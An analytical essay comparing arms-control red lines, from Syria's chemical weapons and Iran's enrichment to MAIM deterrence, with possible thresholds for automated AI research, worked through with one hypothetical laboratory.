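On 20 August 2012 President Obama told reporters that his red line on Syria was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said this would change his calculus but did not say what he would do. By December, after reports that Syrian forces were preparing sarin, he was warning only against using the weapons.

Investigators could establish whether someone had used sarin, because chemists can find traces of it in blood and soil, but Obama's red line of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons specified no amount. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Syria had used sarin on a small scale. In June it said the agencies had high confidence and estimated that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people. Obama responded by increasing aid to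 the rebels.

Rockets carrying sarin then hit suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013. The United States counted 1,429 dead, while Britain said at least 350 and France at least 281. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker. All three governments blamed the Syrian army, and the attack had crossed the line by any of their counts.

Obama still did not strike. The British parliament voted 285 to 272 against joining an attack, after a debate in which many members recalled the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Two days later Obama said the United States should act but asked Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

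Obama's line put him under pressure to attack in 2013, but he didn't because of domestic politics and the Russian offer. His threat probably got more chemicals removed than a few days of bombing would have. But Syria had not declared everything, and in April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Within three days, President Trump, who had announced no line of his own, fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base.

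### Israel's line at 20 percent

On 27 September 2012, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line near the top. He said Iran must not finish the stage of enrichment that would give it enough uranium enriched to 20 percent for one bomb. He gave no figure in kilograms, but analysts commonly put the amount at about 240 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride.

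Inspectors could measure this well because they regularly weighed Iran's declared stock. The 240-kilogram figure was less exact than it looked. If the plant leaves only 0.3 percent in the tails, 188 kilograms of the gas is enough for one significant quantity. A real plant starting from such rich feed would probably leave more, so 240 kilograms was a reasonable estimate that allowed for some waste.

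Iran stayed below the line. By November 2013 it had made about 410 kilograms of the gas but held only 196, having fed most of the rest into a plant that turned it into oxide for reactor fuel. Oxide did not count towards the line, although Iran could have turned it back into gas. That would have taken time, and inspectors might have noticed. Iran also installed thousands more centrifuges, which the line did not cover. These shortened the time it would need to enrich the gas further. An interim deal that November halted 20 percent enrichment.

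Netanyahu credited his line with holding Iran back. The timing only partly supports this, because Iran had already put about half of its gas enriched to 20 percent into conversion by August 2012, a month before the speech. The line may have encouraged Iran to continue converting, but Iran also needed the fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

After the 2015 nuclear deal broke down, the 2012 line did not predict when Israel would attack. By early 2022 Iran had more uranium enriched to 20 percent than the line allowed, as well as a growing stock enriched to 60 percent. Iran blamed Israel for sabotage at its Natanz plant in April 2021, but Israel did not openly bomb Iran's enrichment plants until 2025.

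### The attacks on Iran

Before the June 2025 attacks, Trump's stated line was that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon. His government also demanded that Iran stop enriching, and he had given Iran 60 days to reach an agreement. Israel attacked on the sixty-first day. Netanyahu said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had begun taking steps to turn it into weapons.

Outsiders had good measurements of the uranium but knew much less about work on the weapon itself. In March the US director of national intelligence had testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The IAEA's Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June, but its director-general said a few days later that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

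Iran's enrichment explains why Israel wanted to attack, but the timing seems to have depended on opportunity. Netanyahu said that in November 2024, months before Trump set his deadline, he ordered preparations for an attack originally planned for the following April. When he gave the order, Israel had already damaged Iran's air defences and killed the leader of Hezbollah, Iran's most powerful ally in the region.

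The nuclear line was even harder to apply when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, because inspectors had not seen the enriched uranium for more than eight months. Iran's nuclear program was also only one of several reasons for the attack. Trump said he would keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon and destroy its missiles and navy, and he urged Iranians to take over their government. In January he had threatened to intervene if Iran killed protesters. Its security forces killed thousands, but the attack came weeks later, two days after a round of nuclear talks in Geneva.

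So many reasons were offered for the decision that no single threshold explains it. That is a problem for deterrence, because a threat works only if the other side believes it can avoid attack by not crossing the threshold. Iranian officials could hardly have known which concession would have been enough.

### Clear lines and vague ones

A clear line shows a rival what to avoid and how far it can safely go. In January 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defence perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded five months later, though historians disagree about how much the speech mattered. Iran's handling of its 20 percent uranium is a milder example. A government that draws a clear line also has to attack or lose credibility if someone crosses it.

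A vague threshold avoids implying that everything below it is permitted, but a rival may misjudge where it lies. Suppose a state can measure its rival's progress on a scale of 0 to 200 and will attack at 100. A rival that knows this can safely go to 99. Now suppose the rival believes only that the threshold lies between 60 and 140, with every point equally likely. A cautious rival that accepts a 10 percent risk of attack stops at 68, while a bold one that accepts a 50 percent risk goes to 100. The vague threshold restrains the cautious rival more than a clear threshold would, but it creates a 50 percent chance of war with the bold rival.

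The kind of rival a state faces therefore matters a great deal. MIRI notes that states are often risk-averse, which favours deterrence, but that fear of losing a race to superintelligence could lead them to take risks they would normally refuse.

Defenders of MAIM want to combine both approaches. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ambiguous lines and clarify them through ongoing talks. They point out that American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying how destructive, and that nobody has taken down the US power grid. They add that courts apply deliberately imprecise terms such as "reasonable", and that people still obey the law.

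Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that NATO countries have no clear threshold for shooting down a Russian jet or drone in their airspace, but that Russia would probably intrude more aggressively if it knew they would never do so.

These examples show that deterrence can work even when the threatened state is unsure what the response will be. But in these cases the state making the threat, or the judge, can usually find out what was done. A government notices when its power grid fails and can see an aircraft in its airspace on radar, and a court hears evidence from both sides before it applies the word "reasonable". With automated AI research, the state making the threat may not know what was done.

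### Can a state deter what it cannot see?

Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new model design that makes each chip far more useful. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025, by their own account.

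The errors could reinforce each other. If each government thinks the other will attack once it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first. Spying to reduce the uncertainty might not ease tensions, because an agent who learns how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough may also learn how to copy it. Arnold still regards MAIM as a useful starting point. He wants states to track algorithms, data, talent and energy as well as chips, and to set clear thresholds for action.

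MIRI adds that even developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and that further training and better software can extend its abilities after others have tested it. A model built for ordinary programming may also be good at AI research. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, satellites and radar can detect it before it arrives, and the victim can be fairly sure that its retaliation will work. AI development has no equivalent event, and sabotage may fail. The threat of sabotage may also not be credible, since sabotage invites retaliation. The 2018 US nuclear posture review suggested that Washington might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which a Chinese leader would have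 to consider before attacking an American data centre.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this comparison sets the wrong standard. MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't need a guaranteed second strike. It can also be useful without certainty, because a state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection and may choose slower, less threatening methods. They also argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM.

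That last point is partly right, since a frightened government might attack even if no one had written a theory of deterrence. But under MAIM, states would also prepare ways to sabotage AI projects and avoid protecting their own with measures that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Those choices could make it easier to act on a false alarm.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that, if talks fail, early and limited sabotage would tell a rival that it had crossed a line. They also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. It is hard for sabotage to be both anonymous and a clear warning. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for months before anyone identified it, and an engineer who thinks a machine has broken on its own learns nothing about another government's red lines. The state behind the sabotage would have to reveal at least that the failure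 was deliberate, and preferably the reason for it.

How much time a state would have to disrupt a rival's project is also in dispute. Critics fear that fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, which would be plenty of time. Even if those projections are right, the state could use only the time left after it detects the project, as with a nuclear breakout.

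Sabotage may also only buy time. MIRI notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The attackers in Iran knew where the main plants were, yet most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent apparently survived, and a model or an algorithm is easier to copy and hide than a tonne of equipment.

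Delaney tries to put a number on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it will then delay American development by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplied together,

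0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and small changes to them add up. Lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15 percent, and raising each by ten would increase it to 39 percent. Delaney also thinks reasonable people could disagree about whether success would be worth the risk of nuclear war.

### US-China talks at the end of November 2026

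The US and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about a threshold for automated research. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

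Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification and do not limit what either country develops. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that help rivals avoid an accidental war) rather than arms control. Such a channel could still help in a case like the Chinese ship's if officials used it before acting.

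The incident channel needs its own threshold. According to Huxiu's commentary in late September, the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, or whether one side alone could define when it must notify the other.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the more general Chinese account, Xi calls for coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, with no mention of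 a military pledge (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

By 28 November, neither government had explained how Trump and Xi's pledge to keep humans in charge of military AI would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The pledge concerns the use of AI in war, so a laboratory could automate all of its research without breaking it. Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

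## Applying the precedents to automated AI research

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to treat fully autonomous AI research as a red line, but they give no proxy, number or rule for measuring it. The older arms control regimes suggest five ways to define the threshold: a stock, a time, a list with a purpose clause, a pair of parameters, and an index. Explosive yield has no counterpart, because automated research produces no single event that a distant instrument could record.

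We can compare the five using the earlier example of a laboratory where 5,000 AI agents propose, code and analyse experiments while forty people choose among the proposals. Suppose each agent makes two proposals a day, the agents use the best commercially available model, and their experiments run on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The thresholds below are illustrations, not official proposals.

### Definitions in use in 2026

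Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Research would be fully automated once this process no longer needed people. The definitions AI companies use require much less than full automation.

The AI company Anthropic has a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI rather than a larger supply of chips. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

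This threshold measures speed rather than autonomy, so a laboratory could cross it while people still made every important decision. A laboratory that had automated everything could also stay below the threshold because it had too few chips for its experiments.

OpenAI defines its goals by job title. In September, the company said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. It also wants the law to require companies to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement. According to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist,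 Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Regulating configurations is promising because an inspector could look up whether an agent has permission to start a training run, whereas finding out what the agent can do requires a test.

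### Computing power as a stock

The AI version of a significant quantity could be an amount of computing power assigned to research agents, say 5,000 H100s. If the model has 100 billion parameters and each agent produces 100 tokens a second, the laboratory's agents need 10¹⁷ operations a second. An H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed supplies about 4 × 10¹⁴, so the agents need

10¹⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 250 chips,

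or 1,000 if they use the chips a quarter as efficiently. Either way, the laboratory is well below the limit.

If the 20,000 chips running experiments also count, the laboratory is at four times the limit, but so is a laboratory where 500 people design the same experiments themselves. This broad count therefore does not separate automated research from ordinary research, though it is easier to observe because the 20,000 chips and their cooling draw about 28 megawatts. The narrow count, which leaves those chips out, is closer to what governments fear, but the chips it covers draw about 350 kilowatts and would be very hard to pick out inside a large data centre.

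Developers can also reassign chips quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra class of models for security reasons. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and error) on Astra models fell by 59.2 percent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI was following its own rule, but a state evading a treaty could move chips just as fast. The IAEA assumes that a state needs at least a week to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts. The equivalent conversion time for chips might be the few minutes it takes to load a different program.

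A fixed stock would also become outdated quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values this use at the prices outside customers pay. If the number of chips the laboratory's agents needed grew at the same rate, it would rise from 250 to 5,000 in a little over four months.

### Time to full automation

Some advocates of a pause on frontier AI would apply the Iran deal's concept of breakout time to AI. They propose that states set limits so that even a well-funded team that broke the rules would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, such as fully autonomous self-improvement. The margin is longer than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict. If the estimate were badly wrong, governments might still have a year.

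As with centrifuges and uranium, negotiators could trade one limit for another. Allowing a stronger model but fewer chips might give the same breakout time as allowing a weaker model and twice as many chips. If someone leaked a better algorithm, the authority running the pause could lower the limits or even order developers to delete their strongest models.

The calculation has the same form as the nuclear one:

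breakout time = progress still needed ÷ speed of progress

Inspectors can measure both parts for uranium, but for AI both are estimates. The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR examined Anthropic's internal data this autumn and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

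Suppose the hypothetical laboratory has the same speed-up, and experts judge that it would be 18 months from full automation at the old pace. Its breakout time is then 18 ÷ 2 = 9 months, but it could be anywhere from 18 ÷ 3 = 6 months to 18 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 14 months. A 12-month threshold lies inside that range, and the experts' 18-month estimate may itself be wrong.

AI progress may also accelerate, because a model can speed up the work on its successor, though how much it does so is disputed. Uranium enrichment also gets faster towards the end, but not because the uranium already enriched makes the centrifuges spin faster. It speeds up only because less work remains, and anyone can calculate by how much.

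A margin measured in time is still closely tied to what governments care about, which is whether they could respond. The margin can also stay the same while the limits used to maintain it change. But some companies may already be inside it. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is about 15 months away, so a two-year margin would mean rolling back existing models as well as stopping new ones. Inspectors could not confirm the rollback, because they have no way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

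### A list backed by a purpose clause

OpenAI sorts its agents' work using a list from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Negotiators could turn these phases into schedules. The strictest would cover agents that decide what to work on and where to send computing power, and any use of them would have to be declared. Agents that write research code would have to be declared above a certain scale. Agents that only watch training runs for faults would have to be declared only in very large numbers, just as phosgene must be declared only in large quantities.

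The strictest schedule would interrupt little work at present. OpenAI reports that high-level planning remains a minimal fraction of what its agents write. But that fraction is a poor measure of the agents' influence, since an agent can write 10,000 lines of code to test an idea and a single line to abandon it.

Developers could get around a list by renaming or rearranging the work, so the list would also need a general clause. The clause might forbid using AI to develop more capable AI unless people direct the work and the types and quantities of AI are consistent with their direction.

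The quantity test is useful here. The laboratory's agents make 10,000 proposals a day, or 250 for each of the forty people. In an eight-hour day, that leaves just under two minutes per proposal, or about 12 seconds if only four people made the choices. As with 5 tonnes of nerve agent supposedly kept for testing protective suits, the quantity makes the explanation implausible. The clause would probably apply to this laboratory even though a person approves every experiment.

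An older statement from an international meeting of AI scientists in Beijing has no such test. It says that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval", a requirement that four people clicking "approve" every 12 seconds would meet.

However, an inspector needs the laboratory's staffing and approval records to apply the quantity test, and a foreign government would rarely see them. A laboratory could also batch proposals so that forty people made 100 large decisions a day instead of 10,000 small ones, so the drafters would have to define what counts as one decision.

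### Autonomy and scale

Hendrycks's example of a destabilising project already combines two parameters, scale ("thousands" of AIs) and autonomy ("fully automated"). A numerical version might cover any project with at least 1,000 agents that can each work for seven days without a human decision.

Requiring both thresholds to be met would cause fewer false alarms than using either alone. It would exempt a student who leaves one agent running for a month, and a company whose 10,000 agents each fix one bug and then stop.

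The hypothetical laboratory has five times the threshold number of agents, but people choose among their proposals every day, so the agents formally count as autonomous for only one day. Autonomy and scale trade off, which would give negotiators the same kind of problem the missile regime faced. If the forty people took ten minutes over each proposal, they could review 1,920 a day, less than a fifth of what the agents produce. Without the people, the laboratory could run all 10,000 proposals. Negotiators who followed the missile regime would judge the project by that inherent capability rather than by how its owner currently runs it.

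Inspectors can use the rocket equation to estimate roughly how much range a missile gains from a lighter warhead, but they have no equation for how much worse research gets when nobody checks it. An inspector who applied the inherent-capability rule strictly might have to count any large group of capable agents as fully autonomous, because turning off an approval step can take seconds. The autonomy parameter would then exclude no such group, so the rule would amount to a limit on scale.

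The ratio of agent to human labour is by itself a weak sign of automation. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The hypothetical laboratory runs 5,000 agents around the clock, which amounts to 15,000 eight-hour workdays for every 40 worked by humans, or 375 to 1. But these ratios measure only running time, so an agent that works all night on a mistaken idea raises them as much as one that makes a discovery in the same time.

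### An index of ability

METR's time horizon, the best-known index of AI ability, is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. The hypothetical laboratory's model is below a threshold of 40 hours.

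The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then mean a true horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, a range that includes the threshold. At the current rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

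The hours are also not evenly spaced in difficulty. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The scale is more even above half an hour, so this is less of a problem for a 40-hour threshold than it would have been for one set a few years ago.

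The choice of tasks makes a bigger difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished tasks from its own researchers. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These results imply that OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on tasks of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours.

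The gap is wider if the agents have to be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at an 80 percent success rate. Extrapolating from METR's data gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which is 133 times the 12 minutes Naam derives from OpenAI's internal work. The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The larger figure is a projection, and some of the tasks that researchers hand over may be impossible for anyone. Still, two governments could both choose "time horizon" as their index and get figures for the same technology that differ a hundredfold.

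An average also hides uneven abilities. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still calls humans central to AI development. Models are also weaker at judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Full automation needs such judgement, which is much harder to score than code.

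Anthropic's measure of speed has a similar ambiguity. Cotra reasons that if capabilities are improving twice as fast, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which AI has not accelerated, so the search for better algorithms must be going two to three times as fast. That search needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates an increase of about 10 times, which is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report 12 times.

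If a treaty allowed AI to speed up research fivefold, Anthropic could be far below the limit or at twice the limit, depending on which kind of speed-up the treaty covered.

### Five verdicts on one laboratory

| Device | Illustrative threshold | The laboratory | Crossed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock | 5,000 H100s for research agents | 250 for the agents, 20,250 with experiments | No, unless experiments count |
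| Time | Under 12 months from full automation | 9 months (6 to 14) | Probably |
| List and purpose clause | AI may develop AI only if people direct it | Two minutes of human attention per proposal | Probably |
| Autonomy and scale | 1,000 agents that can work 7 days without a decision | 5,000 agents, reviewed daily | Not as run, but yes by inherent capability |
| Index | 40-hour time horizon | 27 hours (12 to 62) | Probably not |

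These disagreements arise even when every detail of the laboratory is known. A rival government would have to guess most of the third column. It could also pick whichever device supported what it already wanted to do, which is especially dangerous if the consequence is sabotage.

Changing the numbers would change the results, but it wouldn't make the devices agree in general. If the laboratory only replaced its model with a better one, the index would rise and the stock would stay the same. If it dismissed thirty-six of the forty people, it would fall more clearly under the purpose clause, but the stock and the index wouldn't change.

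The four tests show where each device is weak.

| Device | Visible from outside? | Close to the fear? | Lasts? | Hard to sidestep? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock | Large sites only | Loosely | Poorly, as agents and chips improve | No, chips change jobs in minutes |
| Time | No | Yes | Yes, if estimates stay current | Partly, but a hidden algorithm shortens it |
| List and purpose clause | Only with records and staff interviews | Yes | The clause does, the list may not | The clause is harder to sidestep than the list |
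| Autonomy and scale | Scale partly, autonomy no | Fairly | Poorly for scale | No, approval steps are easy to fake |
| Index | Public models only | Partly, it omits judgement | Until models outgrow the tasks | A developer can keep its best model untested |

For automated AI research, no device does well on both of the first two tests. The nuclear regime could rely so heavily on one number because fissile material does well on both.

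### What AI researchers think of red lines

AI researchers have noticed the same conflict. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines were a good idea. Almost all favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting.

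A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the feared intelligence explosion. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model can reach the score without being dangerous, or become dangerous in a way the benchmark does not measure.

In the interviews, for example, one researcher at a leading company named a 40-hour time horizon as an important benchmark and thought it might be five doublings away. The horizon is now 27 hours, and at METR's growth rate it would reach 40 in about two months. If states had made 40 hours their red line in 2025, they would now be preparing to respond early next year, while people at OpenAI still set the research priorities. Another company researcher warned that a near-term threshold might be "not that big of a deal" once AI reached it.

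The study is better evidence of what the objections are than of how many researchers hold them. The team invited 182 people, chosen for their work on the subject or through personal contacts, and 14 percent agreed to be interviewed. It used an AI model to help classify the interviewees' views. The interviews also took place more than a year ago, before most of the progress described above.

### A revision that takes 20 months

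If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10.

By comparison, the old American limit on computer speed doubled about every 11 months at its fastest. The next table shows how much the horizon would grow during some of the procedures that states have used to revise a threshold.

| Procedure | Time | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU objection period for a new compute threshold | 3 to 6 months | 1.8 to 3.2 times |
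| New chemical on a schedule, with no objection | About 12 months | 10 times |
| Novichok amendment | 20 months | 47 times |

A 10 percent error in the doubling time would put the last figure anywhere from 33 to 72. The horizon may not keep growing this fast, but its recent growth is almost as worrying. It rose from about one hour to as many as 27 over the 20 months to November 2026, though METR changed some of the tasks during that time.

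Rapid growth doesn't make every threshold obsolete. If 1,000 hours really were the point of danger, it would remain so however quickly models approached it. The delay does its damage when states discover that they have put the line in the wrong place. Suppose they set it at 1,000 hours and evidence now shows that it should be 100. They begin a revision on the novichok timetable. By the time it takes effect, the horizon is

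27 × 47 ≈ 1,270 hours,

beyond both the new line and the old one.

General wording, such as a purpose clause, is less prone to this delay because it needs no revision when models improve. But the parties would still have to agree on how it applied to each new arrangement of people and agents, which could take as long as changing a numerical threshold.

### The case against limits

Opponents of AI arms control have arguments beyond commercial interest. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research and help secure critical infrastructure. A ban on automated research would stop this work too, and exempting it would be difficult because research into controlling a model often resembles research into improving one, much as defensive work on nerve agents involves making them. However, OpenAI weakens its case by conceding that it does not yet know how to reach full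 recursive self-improvement safely.

Limits might also come too early. If Naam is right about how poorly agents do on real work, states could devote scarce diplomatic effort to a danger that is years away and ban useful tools. Some researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. The arithmetic for the stock gives that worry some support, because if 250 chips can run 5,000 agents, a regime that wanted to find every such group would have to inspect many ordinary buildings.

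The most serious objection is that cheating could bring a far larger advantage than it did under the test ban, when one undetected test gained a state little. Suppose two rivals agree to stop using research agents, but one secretly keeps using them and progresses twice as fast as it would without them. After a year, it has made 24 months of progress and the honest state has made 12. If its pace also increases, the gap grows faster. A government that believes superintelligence would be decisive has good reason to refuse such an agreement.

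This objection is stronger the longer the honest state would take to detect cheating. If it found out after two months, the cheat's lead would be limited to about two months of progress at the old pace. The objection is therefore an argument against an agreement that nobody can verify. It has less force against declarations, since a state that reports what it is doing doesn't have to slow down.

It is also unclear whether the two governments fear the same thing. American and Soviet negotiators never had to persuade each other that hydrogen bombs were possible, but a professor in China told the interviewers that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away, and that Chinese companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. That is one person's impression from 2025, and Xi has since called for keeping AI under human control.

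### Where the analogy fails

Inspectors can account for plutonium because it is conserved, so a thief who takes 8 kilograms leaves the plant 8 kilograms short. AI models and algorithms can be copied. A company that sends a model abroad still has it, and a spy who copies one leaves nothing missing. An engineer can take an important idea to another country just by remembering it. Chips are conserved and countable, but they are only loosely related to automated research.

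In the nuclear case, states also hand over their records to an inspectorate. Companies hold the evidence about automated research and regard it as a trade secret. The most detailed outside account so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster.

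METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot check the conclusion that AI caused most of the acceleration. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress obtain the full version. Giving it to Congress would not help China, because an American company would want to hide such material from Chinese inspectors most of all. METR also investigated at Anthropic's invitation, and under a treaty, a company that expected an unwelcome finding might not invite anyone.

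The remaining difference is that no clear boundary separates assisted from automated research. At OpenAI, the agents' total running time overtook human working hours around June 2026, and nothing visible happened outside the company. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That share could fall gradually to a tenth and then a hundredth without research becoming automated in any particular month.

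Uranium enrichment, like the automation of research, is gradual, and 20 percent is no more natural a boundary than 19 or 21. States could draw a line there because they agreed on what a percentage of uranium-235 was and had instruments to measure it. Automated research has no agreed unit or trusted instrument, so even an arbitrary line would be hard to draw.
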